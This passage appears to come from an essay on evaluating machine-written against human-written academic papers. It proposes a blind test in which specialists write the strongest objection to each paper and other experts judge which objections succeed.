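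The slowest test is whether an argument survives objections over many years. Survival is weak evidence unless capable critics have tried to refute the argument, and many papers never get that attention. Eva and colleagues quote the philosopher Michael Huemer's complaint that his colleagues produce thousands of papers and books that hardly anyone will read. Researchers could speed this up by paying specialists for the best objection to each of a set of human and machine papers, without telling them which is which. Other specialists would then decide which objections succeed. This would still rely on expert judgement, but of specific objections instead of whole papers.
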